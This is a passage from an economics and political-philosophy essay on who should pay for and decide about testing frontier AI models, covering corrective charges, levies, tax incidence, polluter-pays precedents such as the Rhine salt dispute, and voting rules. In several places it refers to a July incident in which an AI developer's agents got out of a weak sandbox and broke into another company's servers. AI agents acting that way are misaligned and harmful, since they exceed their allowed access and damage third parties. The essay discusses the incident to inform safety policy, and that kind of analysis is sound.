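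|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20.4 | No |
| Flat levy of $20 million | 21.0 | 40.4 | No |
| Flat release fee of $100 million | 101.0 | 120.4 | No |
| Levy of $20 million, waived for tested models | 21.0 | 20.4 | Yes |
| A quarter of the outsiders' loss | 26.0 | 30.4 | No |
| Half of the outsiders' loss | 51.0 | 40.4 | Yes |
| All of the outsiders' loss | 101.0 | 60.4 | Yes |

An untested model costs the developer $101 million under both the flat release fee and the full charge. Only the full charge makes the developer test, because only that charge is likely to fall after a test. At most, the release fee might lead the developer to abandon a barely profitable model.

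A tax on profits also leaves the decision unchanged, because the developer still loses money by testing. At a rate of 30%, with all costs deductible, the loss shrinks from $19.4 million to $13.6 million. A tax on computing can increase the loss, because the test itself uses computing.

These taxes can still pay for evaluation. A funding levy raises money for oversight, and its amount doesn't depend on the payer's conduct. If an agency collected $20 million from the developer and spent it on the test, the test would produce its full $60.6 million benefit whether or not the developer supported it. A levy may be enough if the government knows which test it wants.

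The levy gives the developer too little reason to build the model more safely. Suppose that a $10 million change in training would cut the chance of the fault from 2% to 1%. With the agency's test already in place, the change would cut the chance of a fault that the test misses from 0.8% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth $20.2 million to everyone combined but only $0.2 million to the developer, so the developer pays its levy and leaves the training as it is. A corrective charge rises with the harm a party causes. If it covered the outsiders' whole loss, the developer would gain the full $20.2 million from the change and would make it. The developer would still buy the test, which would then be worth $30.3 million. The agency could try to order the change instead, but it would first have to know that such a change existed.

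However, a corrective charge is a poor source of steady income. If it succeeds in reducing harm, its revenue falls, but evaluators still need to be paid. A government could sensibly use a levy to fund the people who measure the risk and a separate corrective charge to make developers reduce it.

### Taxing AI for three purposes

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes three purposes for a tax on AI: correcting harmful activity by pricing it, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and funding regulatory capacity. The purpose determines what the government should tax. A corrective tax needs a base that is close to the harm and that the company can reduce. Profits may be a better base for redistribution. To fund oversight, a government might tax whatever creates the need for it, such as the computing used to train a frontier model.

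Faivre and Cen cite tobacco precedents. Fees on tobacco companies help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of their products, and California has spent part of its tobacco tax on prevention education in schools. But revenue reaches such uses reliably only if the law reserves it for them. Faivre and Cen also see a political advantage in taxes, because the US Senate can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger one.

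They compare several instruments without recommending a single one:

| Instrument | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the use of AI services, for example per token (a unit of text) | Customers' use of models | Misses most training by developers |
| Tax on purchases of data centre computing | Training and use | Companies can build their own data centres |
| Tax on data centres' electricity and water | All computing on the site | Falls first on the operator, which may not be the developer |
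| Tax on unusually high profits | The companies that gain most from large models | Does not distinguish harmful from beneficial uses |
| Lower tax for models that do well on set benchmarks | Companies' results on safety, fairness or privacy | Companies may pass the test without reducing the risk |

Taxes on use, computing, electricity or profits would not make the developer in the test example run the test. Testing would not lower the first three, and a tax on profits would return only part of the test's cost. The benchmark discount might lead the developer to test, since it works like the waived levy, but it would reward only what the benchmark measures.

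For catastrophic and biological risks, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, though they acknowledge that such taxes do not price the harm itself. They are wary of taxing models above a certain size, since developers could restructure their work to stay just below the threshold. For some other harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, they think a price may be wrong in principle, because it implies that a company may violate people's rights if it pays enough. They also warn that a company may treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before, which especially worries them where harm is irreversible, as it may be with unsafe AI development. A government that finds a risk of mass death unacceptable should forbid the release rather than tax it.

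### Who really pays

The party that legally owes a tax may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the tax's incidence, and it depends on how prices, wages and contracts change once the tax is in force.

Suppose an AI subscription costs $100 a month and a government charges the developer $9 for each one it sells. The developer raises the price to $106. It keeps $97 after the charge, so it bears $3 of the charge and the customer bears $6. If the government charged the customer instead, the list price would fall to $97, and the customer would still pay $106 in all.

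The split depends on which side can more easily walk away. In a competitive market, and for a small tax, it follows a simple formula:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1%, here omitting the minus sign for demand. In the example, supply has an elasticity of 2 and demand an elasticity of 1, so buyers bear two thirds. If the elasticities were reversed because customers could easily switch to something else, buyers would bear only one third, or $3. Frontier AI has few sellers, so the formula is only a guide. A levy that does not vary with sales is harder to pass on, at least at first, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer.

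The party that is charged can pass the cost on to others. A data centre operator that pays a tax on electricity can raise the rent it charges developers, which can then raise their prices to businesses and households. Faivre and Cen warn that smaller companies and users on low incomes could end up paying. Some of them may also be at risk from the models, so a law that charges developers can leave some of the cost with the people it was supposed to protect. For example, a hospital that buys an AI service and runs servers that an AI agent might attack would pay part of the tax through its subscription.

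A corrective charge can still work when the developer passes the cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen observe that higher prices can reduce demand for the harmful activity. This helps when harm grows with use, as it does with the electricity a model consumes, but it helps less when a single fault could cause the whole loss, however many customers the model has. In that case, the charge has to change the developer's behavior, which it can do even if prices rise. A developer that tests its model saves $60 million in expected charges and can undercut a rival that doesn't test.

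### Harm that nobody has measured

Setting a corrective charge seems to require the knowledge that an evaluation is supposed to produce. Before the test, nobody knows whether the model has the fault, and the 2% chance and the $5 billion loss would also be guesses. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe "inherently speculative" and note that it is hard to forecast which abilities attackers will exploit. Electricity and water use are far easier to measure, but a government can infer little from them about whether a model will break into someone's servers.

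One option is to charge the developer after the harm has happened, when the authorities can count the loss. The developer then has to estimate the risk beforehand, which it is better placed to do than a tax office. This fails if the loss exceeds what the developer can pay, or if nobody can trace the loss to its model.

Another option is to set a default charge for untested models. The government could assume that each one carries the 2% risk, charge its developer $100 million, and lower the charge if an evaluation supports a lower estimate. Developers would then have a reason to pay for evaluations, because they would be the ones paying when a model's risk is unknown. They would also have a strong interest in a favourable result. A default set too high would keep safe and useful models off the market.

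The charge does not have to be exact, either. In the test example, the developer tests if it expects to pay at least about a third of the outsiders' loss, so a government could underestimate the harm by half and the developer would still test. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government unsure of the harm could set the tax low to limit the damage to the market while still raising revenue. But a charge of a quarter of the loss would raise money without getting the developer to test. These replies are fairly convincing for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for insurers and governments to learn what they cost. They are weak for an engineered pandemic, because there is no record of past losses and nobody could pay afterwards.

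### External benefits

Developers also create benefits that nobody pays them for. Pigou's reasoning applies to these too, and a government that charges for the harms but ignores the benefits may deter the release of a model that would do more good than harm. Suppose a developer would make $30 million from a tested model, after paying for the test and allowing for its own possible loss. The model would also bring outsiders $90 million in benefits, perhaps through published research, and $40 million in expected harm. Society would gain $80 million from its release. But if the developer had to pay a $40 million charge for the expected harm, it would lose $10 million and withhold the model.

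This does not justify dropping the charge, because without it the developer would release the model but skip the test, and society's gain would fall to $39.4 million. A $90 million subsidy for the benefits, paid alongside the charge for the harm, would make the release profitable and preserve the developer's reason to test. The right amount is hard to estimate, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The subsidy should also exclude benefits that customers pay for. For example, a company that buys a model to write its software benefits from it, but its subscription already rewards the developer for that benefit.

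More broadly, Faivre and Cen warn that taxes could slow investment in a technology that may increase productivity for a long time. The risk is greatest for taxes on all computing or all use, because they also fall on harmless work. A charge tied to harm would fall mainly on the models that cause it, if the government could identify them.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A charge in one country gives developers a reason to move their work to another, an effect economists call leakage. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could move data centres, training, intellectual property or reported profits to places with lower taxes. Companies that stayed might spend less on research and fall behind foreign competitors. In the test example, a developer facing the full charge would gain $59.4 million by moving to a country without one, since it would skip the test and bear only its own expected loss of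 $1 million. If the model could harm people anywhere, the country that imposed the charge would lose both the revenue and the test, and its residents would still face the risk.

A lower charge would give the developer less reason to leave. If the charge were half of the outsiders' loss, the developer would still test, but its gain from leaving would fall to $39.4 million, which may be less than the cost of moving staff and equipment. Countries could also adopt the same charge together, as Faivre and Cen recommend, though each would be tempted to charge less than the others.

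They also suggest taxing the use of AI services, because customers are less likely to move than data centres are. A developer that trained its models abroad would still owe the tax on sales in a large market. But this tax would not have covered the internal prototype involved in the July breach, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. A charge owed in the country where the harm occurs would also cover a prototype, provided that country's government could make a foreign developer pay.

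## Should those who bear the harm pay?

A corrective charge sends the bill for evaluation to the developer. Olson's principle seems to send it to the bearers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluation and mitigation benefit the people whom a model would otherwise harm.
2. Those who benefit from a collective good should pay for it.
3. So the people whom a model would otherwise harm should pay for evaluation and mitigation.

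The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

### Other people who gain from a safer model

Evaluating external harms benefits developers, their investors and their customers, as well as the people who would bear the harm. When a developer's agents break into someone else's servers, the developer bears part of the loss, as OpenAI did after the July breach, and its investors share it. Customers gain from a model that is less likely to misbehave. If those who benefit from evaluation should pay for it, all of these groups owe a share.

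If each side paid in proportion to its benefit, the developer's share could be very small. In the invented example, a $20 million test for a serious fault was worth $60 million to outsiders and $0.6 million to the developer. The developer would therefore pay about $200,000 and the outsiders $19.8 million.

But these figures assume that the developer would otherwise release the model untested. Suppose instead that the law forbids releasing untested models, and that this one would earn $500 million. The test is then worth far more to the developer than $0.6 million, because it allows the developer to sell the model. Outsiders gain no safety from the test, because the model would not be released without it. Once the model is released, they face the $40 million of expected harm from faults that the test misses. By the same argument, the developer and its customers should then pay the full cost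 of the test.

### The entitlement baseline

Whether testing a model counts as a benefit to the people it could harm depends on who starts with which rights, which economists and lawyers call the entitlement baseline. If a developer has the right to expose people to an untested model, testing benefits those people, and they may have to pay for it. If people have a right not to face that risk, testing gives them only what the developer already owed them, and they should not be charged for it.

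Coase's defenders can reply that this objection assumes its conclusion. Harm is reciprocal, in Coase's sense, because protecting one side imposes a loss on the other. Driving, building and selling medicine all put strangers at some risk, and a right to be free of every risk would forbid them all. Releasing a model is not necessarily wrong just because it might hurt someone. Paying may also be prudent. If outsiders can get a test worth $60 million to them for $20 million, refusing on principle leaves them $40 million worse off.

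This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the developer has a better claim to the right than those who bear the harm. Coase's argument about free bargaining was about which precautions people would take, not which side should end up poorer.

The choice of who holds the right matters most when bargaining is expensive. Reynolds (2019), in *Why Don't States Implement the Polluter Pays Principle?*, cites the legal scholar Robert Cooter's advice that the law should then give the right to whoever is likely to value it more. In the example, the outsiders value the test at $60 million and the developer would agree to it for $19.4 million, so the right should go to the outsiders. But if the right were absolute and each of a million households could veto a release, a single household could keep a useful model off the market.

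According to Reynolds, the prevailing rule since the middle of the twentieth century has been that a country may create risks for its neighbours but must take due care to limit them. This is a compromise between letting countries pollute their neighbours freely and giving those neighbours a full right to be free of pollution. Until the twentieth century, a country could in effect pollute freely, because its neighbours could not block what crossed the border. A full right to be free of such pollution would amount to an international polluter-pays rule, which countries praise more often than they apply. About half of the agreements in force that contain this principle are purely European, and the rest invoke it without binding anyone.

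Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would pay for the care it owes, including any reasonable test, and bearers who wanted more protection could buy it. A test that returns three times its cost would surely count as reasonable care. Bearers would have a much weaker claim to have the developer pay for a $20 million test that reduced their expected loss by only $1 million. They would therefore still have some role in paying, but a much smaller one than the original argument gave them.

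### Who has to prove danger or safety

A duty of care is hard to apply when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose the law allows a 1% chance of a serious fault, and after the available tests experts put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 3%. The developer cannot release the model yet if it must prove that the model is safe, but it can if opponents must prove that the model is dangerous. The side with the burden of proof also has the stronger reason to pay for the next test, so the rule that assigns the burden helps to decide who pays.

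One critic has argued in print that evaluation regimes put this burden on the public. In the critic's view, outside evaluators assume that companies may continue until a third party demonstrates a dangerous ability, while donors and taxpayers fund the search for that ability and the companies give up almost nothing in return. The critic argues that companies should have to stop until they can show that their research will not cause human extinction, because leading experts warn that AI could do so and disagree about how likely that is. The critic also thinks that evaluation has drawn money and attention away from campaigns for binding laws.

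Defenders of evaluation answer that evaluators did not choose this arrangement. In common-law countries, an activity is generally legal until legislators restrict it, and the public has to persuade them to do so. Competent evaluators may make that easier, because legislators can then require a test that already exists. Congress tightened American drug law in stages, requiring companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938 and, in 1962, to prove that a drug works before selling it.

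It is also unclear what would count as proof. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". If no test can show that a system is safe, a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, which some critics of evaluation would welcome. A more modest rule would require the developer to produce specified evidence at its own expense before release, and leave the authorities to judge it. But the critic has a good point that when release is the default, the public pays to look for the danger and also suffers the harm if the search fails.

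### The Netherlands and the Rhine salt

In practice, those who bear a harm have sometimes paid. From 1931, potash mines in Alsace, France, dumped waste salt into the Rhine, which carried it through Germany to the Netherlands. The Dutch take about 65% of their fresh water from the river. Salt spoils the taste of water, corrodes pipes and damages greenhouse crops. In the spring of 1972, Rotterdam's tap water tasted so bad that residents bought bottled water from Norway (Dieperink, *International water negotiations under asymmetry*, 2010).

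The Dutch had first asked France and Germany to freeze their discharges. Both refused and blamed the trouble on the brackish groundwater of a low-lying delta. The Dutch then quietly dropped the polluter-pays principle and, for practical reasons, offered to share the cost of cuts at the mines. A working group had estimated the damage to the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders, and the mines reportedly could not afford to pay alone. The mines also accounted for only 85 of the 265 kilograms of chloride that crossed the Dutch border each second in 1960.

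Ministers agreed in 1972 on how to split the cost, and the Rhine chloride convention of 1976 adopted their split. The Netherlands would pay 34%, France and Germany 30% each, and Switzerland 6%. In return, France would cut the mines' chloride discharges by 60 kilograms a second. The first cut, of 20 kilograms a second, would cost 132 million francs.

This was only partly a case of victims paying a polluter, since German and Swiss industry also put salt in the river. The countries shared the cost of cuts at the French mines, which were the least-cost avoider. According to a 1990 negotiating document quoted in the arbitral award in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case Concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004), they had decided to make the cuts there "on behalf of all the polluters" because this was the most cost-effective option.

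The payments did not bring quick results. The other three countries sent their money soon after the convention, but people in Alsace feared that injecting the salt underground would spoil their water. In 1979 the French government decided not to put the convention to parliament, and the Netherlands recalled its ambassador. France ratified in 1985. Drilling at the main injection site stopped the next year because the deep rock could not absorb enough waste. In 1988 ministers rejected the second phase as too inefficient and costly, according to the ICPR, the Rhine countries' joint commission.

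A cheaper deal in 1991 kept the same cost shares. France would store salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border exceeded 200 milligrams per litre, and all four countries would help pay to divert salty water away from a Dutch drinking-water lake. Between 1991 and 1998, storage at the mines cut discharges by an average of about 3.8 kilograms a second, compared with the 60 promised in the 1976 convention. Storage helped prevent the worst peaks, but most of the fall in the river's salt came from reductions elsewhere. The last mine closed in 2004.

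Dieperink nonetheless considers the payments the most important Dutch tactic, because France took on some responsibility for finding a solution once it agreed to accept money. He also cites a count of 27 treaties on pollution that flows mainly one way. The downstream country paid in 22 of them, probably more because of unequal bargaining power than because of fairness. The Netherlands needed an agreement because France could go on dumping salt without one.

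The accounts led to one more dispute, over how much unspent money France had to return. The arbitrators ordered it to repay about 119 million francs. But they gave no weight to the Dutch argument based on the polluter-pays principle, which they did not regard as part of general international law. The later *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine*, signed in 1999, requires the Rhine countries to be guided by several principles, including polluter pays.

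### New York City and its watershed

New York City's payments achieved more. About 90% of the city's water comes from the Catskill and Delaware watersheds, which are largely forested and lie to the north-west, and the city does not filter it. Federal rules require filtration unless the supplier obtains a waiver. In 1997, after three years of negotiation, the city signed an agreement with the state, the federal Environmental Protection Agency, upstate communities and several environmental groups. The city would pay to keep the water clean at its source and would receive a waiver in exchange.

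The National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020) puts spending since 1997 at $2.5 billion, or about $100 million a year. The money paid for land, better sewage treatment, work on streams and help for farmers. All 42 sewage treatment plants in the region west of the Hudson now have advanced treatment, and the phosphorus they release into streams has fallen by more than 90%. A voluntary programme for household septic tanks did less well.

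For comparison, New York State DEC's *New York City Water Supply* estimates that a filtration plant would have cost $8 billion to $10 billion to build and about $1 million a day to run. The running costs alone would have been more than three times the programme's yearly budget. Circle of Blue's *After More Than Two Decades, Landmark New York City Watershed Protection Plan* quotes a member of the National Academies' panel calling the programme "a remarkable success".

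Besides paying people to stop polluting, the city kept legally enforceable rules on land use in the watershed and compensated communities for the cost of complying with stricter ones. In return, it gave up its power to take land there by compulsion, which it had used in the 1940s and 1950s to build two reservoirs. Upstate residents threatened the city's water supply, but they had also suffered from it, so it would be odd to treat a farmer or septic tank owner there as a polluter who owed the city money.

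The *NYC Watershed MOA* (1997) covers damages for late payment and what happens if the watershed regulations or the city's water supply permit becomes invalid, but this detail has not ended the conflict. In April 2026 the environmental group Riverkeeper, which had joined the 1997 agreement, sued the city over changes to its land programme, accusing it of skipping the required environmental review, according to WAMC's *Environmental group sues NYC over Catskills land use* (2026). A lawyer for the upstate towns calls the suit unfounded.

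### Whether bearers could make such deals with AI developers

Both agreements depended on having few negotiators, harm they could measure, and a contract that specified what the money would buy. Frontier AI risks vary widely on these points.

| Case | Who has to agree | How the parties can measure the harm | What a contract can specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine salt | Four paying countries | Chloride at the Dutch border | Tonnes of salt stored |
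| New York's water | The city, higher governments, upstate communities and environmental groups | Pollutants in streams and reservoirs | Treatment plants, land purchases, farm plans |
| Data centre noise | The operator and a local council | Decibels outside nearby homes | Quieter fans, limits at night |
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Several developers and almost every organisation online | Losses after an attack, disputed estimates before it | Particular tests and sandbox controls |
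| Engineered pandemic | Developers and every government | Disputed estimates only | Particular tests and filters |

Payment by those who bear the harm is well suited to noise from a data centre. A council could pay the operator to install quieter fans and then check the result itself with a microphone, though the operator's duty of care might already require the fans.

Asking those at risk to pay works badly for cyberattacks, even if governments negotiate for the companies at risk, as New York did for its water drinkers. A government cannot measure what an unreleased model can do unless the developer gives it access, whereas the Dutch could sample the Rhine on their own side of the border without asking France. Paying a mine to store its salt keeps that salt out of the river, but paying one developer to delay a dangerous model may achieve little, because a rival may release a similar one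 the next month.

New York also knew what its alternative, a filtration plant, would cost. The plant would have protected the city without any help from upstate, so its cost set an upper limit on what the city should pay. For cyberattacks, the alternative is better security on every exposed server, and a government could at least estimate the cost of that. No comparable purchase would protect a country from an engineered virus.

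A contract that can't specify the reduction in harm tends to pay for activity instead. According to the National Academies, New York's farm programme has this weakness because it tracks the number of farms and plans but doesn't regularly measure water quality. Similarly, a developer paid per test would have reason to run many easy ones.

### Payments that attract more risk

*The Theory of Environmental Policy* (Baumol and Oates, 1975) explains how a subsidy for cleaner production can increase pollution. A tax of $10 per tonne of smoke and a payment of $10 per tonne avoided give a factory the same incentive to cut back. But the tax lowers the factory's profits, while the payment raises them. Over time, the payment keeps weak firms in business and attracts new ones, so total smoke can grow even as each factory emits less.

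Suppose ten developers each release one untested model, and each model brings $100 million of expected harm to outsiders. Payments lead all of them to test, which lowers the expected harm to $40 million per model. If the payments are generous enough to raise the number of models to 26, total expected harm rises from $1 billion to $1.04 billion.

Such a large increase is unlikely for frontier models because they are so expensive to train. The form of payment also matters. A grant that covers only the cost of a test leaves the developer almost no profit, so it should attract few newcomers. Paying a developer to delay a model or remove an ability is riskier because the payment would have to replace lost sales. A developer could then earn money by announcing a dangerous model it never intended to release.

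### Ability to pay

The Dutch agreed to contribute partly because the mines seemed too poor to pay for the cuts alone. That excuse is hard to accept from a leading AI developer, for which a $20 million test is a small addition to the cost of a frontier model. (Paying for a catastrophe is another matter.)

Many of those who bear the harm could pay little for tests. A rural hospital or a small town's water company may face the same attack as a large bank but have a fraction of its budget. A household that can spare $10 will offer at most $10 for protection, even if an attack would ruin it. If bearers paid according to what they were willing to spend, the tests would focus on harms to those with the most money.

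*The Rise and Fall of the Polluter-Pays Principle in Developing Countries* examines laws that make local governments liable for environmental damage, so that victims get compensation even when the polluter is unknown or insolvent. The public pays first, and the government can then try to recover the money from the polluter. The paper suggests that such laws may be desirable where poverty is widespread.

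Future people cannot pay for evaluation now. A government could borrow to fund it and leave later taxpayers to repay the loan, but they would then be contributing to their own protection without having been asked. If nobody borrows or gives on their behalf, a system that charges those who bear the harm will ignore future people's share of the benefit, which could be most of it for the worst catastrophes.

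### Victims who already pay

Those who bear the harm also spend money to protect themselves. Companies repair software, monitor their networks and hire security staff, and some, like Hugging Face, have to rebuild after an attack. Much of this spending would be necessary anyway, because human criminals attack servers too. Where AI agents add to this spending, an evaluation fee would charge the same companies twice for a risk they did not create.

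Defensive spending also hides part of the harm. Suppose AI agents would do $50 million of damage a year to a group of companies. The companies spend $30 million on new defences, and the damage falls to $10 million. Counting only the damage would put the harm at $10 million, although the agents have cost the companies $40 million.

The same thing happened on the Rhine. By 1988, Dutch growers had begun to use rainwater and plant crops less vulnerable to salt, which was one reason the Dutch minister thought the salt problem no longer deserved so much money. But the salt still affected the drinking-water companies. Their association claimed that the government had saved 100 million guilders by refusing to fund the next phase, while leaving the companies to invest another 300 million in treating the water.

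### Public money as a stopgap

There is still a case for taxing those who bear the harm to fund evaluation until developers can be charged. A corrective charge or an industry levy needs legislation, and developers may contest it for years while they continue to release models, but a government can fund evaluators in its next budget. Because taxes are compulsory, individual bearers also can't refuse to contribute. A $20 million test spread over 50 million taxpayers would cost an average of 40 cents each.

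Public money would also mean that evaluators didn't have to rely on the companies they examine for income. METR and Redwood Research worked without a fee after the July breach, but not every evaluator can afford to. Publicly funded evaluators would still not be fully independent, because a developer that controls access to its models can restrict what they see, and ministers may have their own reasons to want a reassuring result.

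The main danger is that temporary public funding becomes permanent. Once taxpayers fund the tests, legislators may feel less pressure to charge developers, and developers can cite the arrangement as proof that safety is a public expense. A government could reduce this danger by setting an end date and recording what it spends on each developer's models, so that it can recover the money once a levy exists. It should use the money only for independent evaluation and leave developers to pay for their own safeguards. It should also state that public funding does not give developers a right to impose the risk, and that victims can still claim compensation.

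## Should those who bear the harm decide?

Hugging Face neither paid for OpenAI's July test nor had any say in how OpenAI ran it. Few people would say it should have paid, but many would say that OpenAI should have had to consider Hugging Face's interests. The right to decide therefore has to be justified separately from the duty to pay.

Governing the evaluation of a frontier model involves at least five decisions: which harms to test for, how much risk is acceptable, who tests, what to publish, and what must happen after a bad result. Those who bear the harm have a much stronger claim to make some of these decisions than others.

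### Five decisions

Those who bear the harm have a good claim to help choose which harms to test for, because they know their own weaknesses. A water company, unlike an AI developer, knows which of its pumps it can still run by hand. Others can help too. Developers know what their models can do, outside experts know which attacks are practical, and a government can order a test that a developer would rather skip. When developers decide alone, they tend to choose narrowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and they tended to cover fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

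How much risk to accept is partly a question of values. An expert may estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but someone still has to judge whether the model is worth that risk. The developer is badly placed to judge because it keeps much of the profit and bears little of the loss. Governments make such judgments about aircraft and power stations, but each is accountable only to its own citizens. The case for letting those who bear the harm decide is strongest on this question, because they lose most if the judgment is wrong.

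People who bear the harm have little claim to run the tests, which require skill and access to the model, but they have reason to care who does. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways to develop tests: by government, by government with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies. They list conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models. Outside assessors could reduce those conflicts, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but it is still hard for anyone to build a test that measures what it is meant to.

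Publishing evaluation results can help those who bear the harm protect themselves, but it can also expose the developer's trade secrets and help attackers, so these interests have to be weighed. The response to a bad result depends most on government, because only a government can compel a developer to stop. Those who bear the harm can reasonably ask to help write the rule for that response in advance, but they can't apply it in an emergency. For example, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face over a weekend, and no public assembly could have met in time.

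Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about several of these decisions in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They defined a threshold as a point beyond which a developer must do more to reduce a risk. Experts answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Proposal | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Companies alone set thresholds | −1.43 |
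| Governments alone set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include affected people set them | 1.08 |
| Research institutions give input | 1.43 |
| The people most affected give input | 1.04 |
| The public gives input | 0.66 |
| Accredited third parties check for breaches | 1.28 |
| Companies check for breaches | 0.79 |
| Companies disclose breaches publicly | 0.81 |

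Many of the respondents were researchers, which may explain why they rated input from research institutions above input from affected people. They supported a pause when a model has an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable (1.27), but were evenly divided on whether exceeding a limit on estimated risk should automatically block release (0.00), mainly because they distrusted the estimates.

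Dividing the decisions among several parties could create an "accountability sink", in which they share responsibility but none of them ends up holding it. A study described in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which collected the judgments of more than 270 experts, warns of this danger. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies most responsible, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Naming one body to answer for each decision would reduce the danger, even if several groups advise it.

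### The all-affected principle

The usual argument for giving those who bear the harm a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Under the principle, people in all these countries should have a say, whether or not Texas or the United States approves.

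The principle is hard to limit because who is affected often depends on what is decided. Hugging Face, for example, was affected only because the sandbox was weak. If only those actually affected could vote, nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) therefore extended the principle to everyone whom a decision might affect. As Fung and Gray describe his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so the electorate for a single software release could be all of humanity. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available rule of inclusion, but he found some of its implications troubling. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that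 the friend's own people should vote in US elections.

*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Another way to narrow it is to give affected people something weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak before a decision-making body, or a requirement that the body review how its decisions affect people. A hospital could then submit evidence about what a developer should test without voting on whether to release the model.

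### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. If someone with a tiny stake has a tiny share of the power, it matters less that almost everyone has some stake.

They also prove a theorem about voting. If each person's vote is given a weight equal to how much the decision affects their interests, and everyone votes for their own interests, the option that does more good in total wins. With equal votes, the towns with the vulnerable water system lost tests worth $480 million to them, because the other 95% of voters would have paid most of the cost. With weighted votes, the towns have a stake of $472 million, which is their benefit minus the $8 million they pay in tax, and everyone else has a stake of $152 million. The tests win by $320 million,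 which equals their net benefit.

Developers have large stakes too. A company that expects to earn $500 million from a model could use the proposal to claim considerable influence over its release. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly answer this by measuring stakes in human flourishing rather than money and allowing extra weight for the worst-off. An investor who loses a hundredth of his wealth has less at stake than a household that loses its savings, even if the investor loses more dollars.

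Even when people's stakes, meaning how much they care about the outcome, can be measured well, a vote is still needed to learn which outcome they want. A bank clearly has a large stake in a model that finds software flaws, but it might want either a quick release, to repair its own systems, or a long delay. Rough information about stakes is also useful. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, show that without further assumptions there is no limit to how bad a vote's winning option can be for total welfare, and that weighting voters by their stakes can create such a limit.

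A harder problem is that people would exaggerate their stakes. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that would make exaggeration less useful. Everyone would receive the same total voting power and could divide it among decisions as they liked. A hospital manager who used most of her voting power on cyber tests would have little left for decisions about data centre noise.

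Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, object to unequal votes because they think people relate as equals only if each has an equal say. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* cites both but argues that unequal weights are compatible with equality when stakes differ. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are right for general elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. Their proposal also provides for people who cannot vote, including future people, whose interests would be represented in proportion to their stakes, probably by the electorate as a whole.

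### Only those subject to the rule

The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote only to those whom a government can command. Its defenders argue that because a state can fine or imprison people who disobey, it owes them a share in making the rules it enforces. An AI model's release affects foreigners but doesn't require them to obey anyone, so the principle gives them no vote on it.

This view has practical advantages. Officials can list the voters before the vote, and because the same people decide on many issues, they can give way on one to gain on another. But if a country allows a release that harms its neighbours, those neighbours have no say, however large their loss. The view also doesn't distinguish between people within a country who are heavily exposed and those who are hardly exposed. It works reasonably well for deciding who may punish a developer, but badly for deciding whose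 losses should count.

### How many people must agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. When only a few must agree, they can impose costs on everyone else. That danger shrinks as the required number rises, and it disappears under unanimity, because anyone who stands to lose can refuse. But reaching a decision becomes slower and more expensive, and near unanimity each member can hold out for a payment. Buchanan and Tullock recommended the rule that minimizes the sum of the costs imposed on others and the costs of reaching a decision.

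Suppose that k is the share of the group that must agree. Let the expected cost imposed on others be 100(1 − k)² and the cost of deciding be 50k², both in millions of dollars and both invented. The sum is lowest when a small increase in k saves exactly as much as it costs:

200(1 − k) = 100k, so k = 2/3.

The total is then about 33, compared with 50 under unanimity and 100 when one member can act alone. If the harm were ten times as large, the best rule would require about 95% of members to agree.

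This is a reason to treat the five decisions differently. A government might set the acceptable risk of a pandemic every few years, for many models at once, and a mistake could be irreversible, so wide consent is worth the time and effort it takes. Stopping agents that have broken into someone's servers is urgent, and a wrong decision does little harm, so one engineer should be able to do it. But Buchanan and Tullock were writing about members of a single group, and even a unanimous vote within a group does not protect people outside it.

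### Why developers may win anyway

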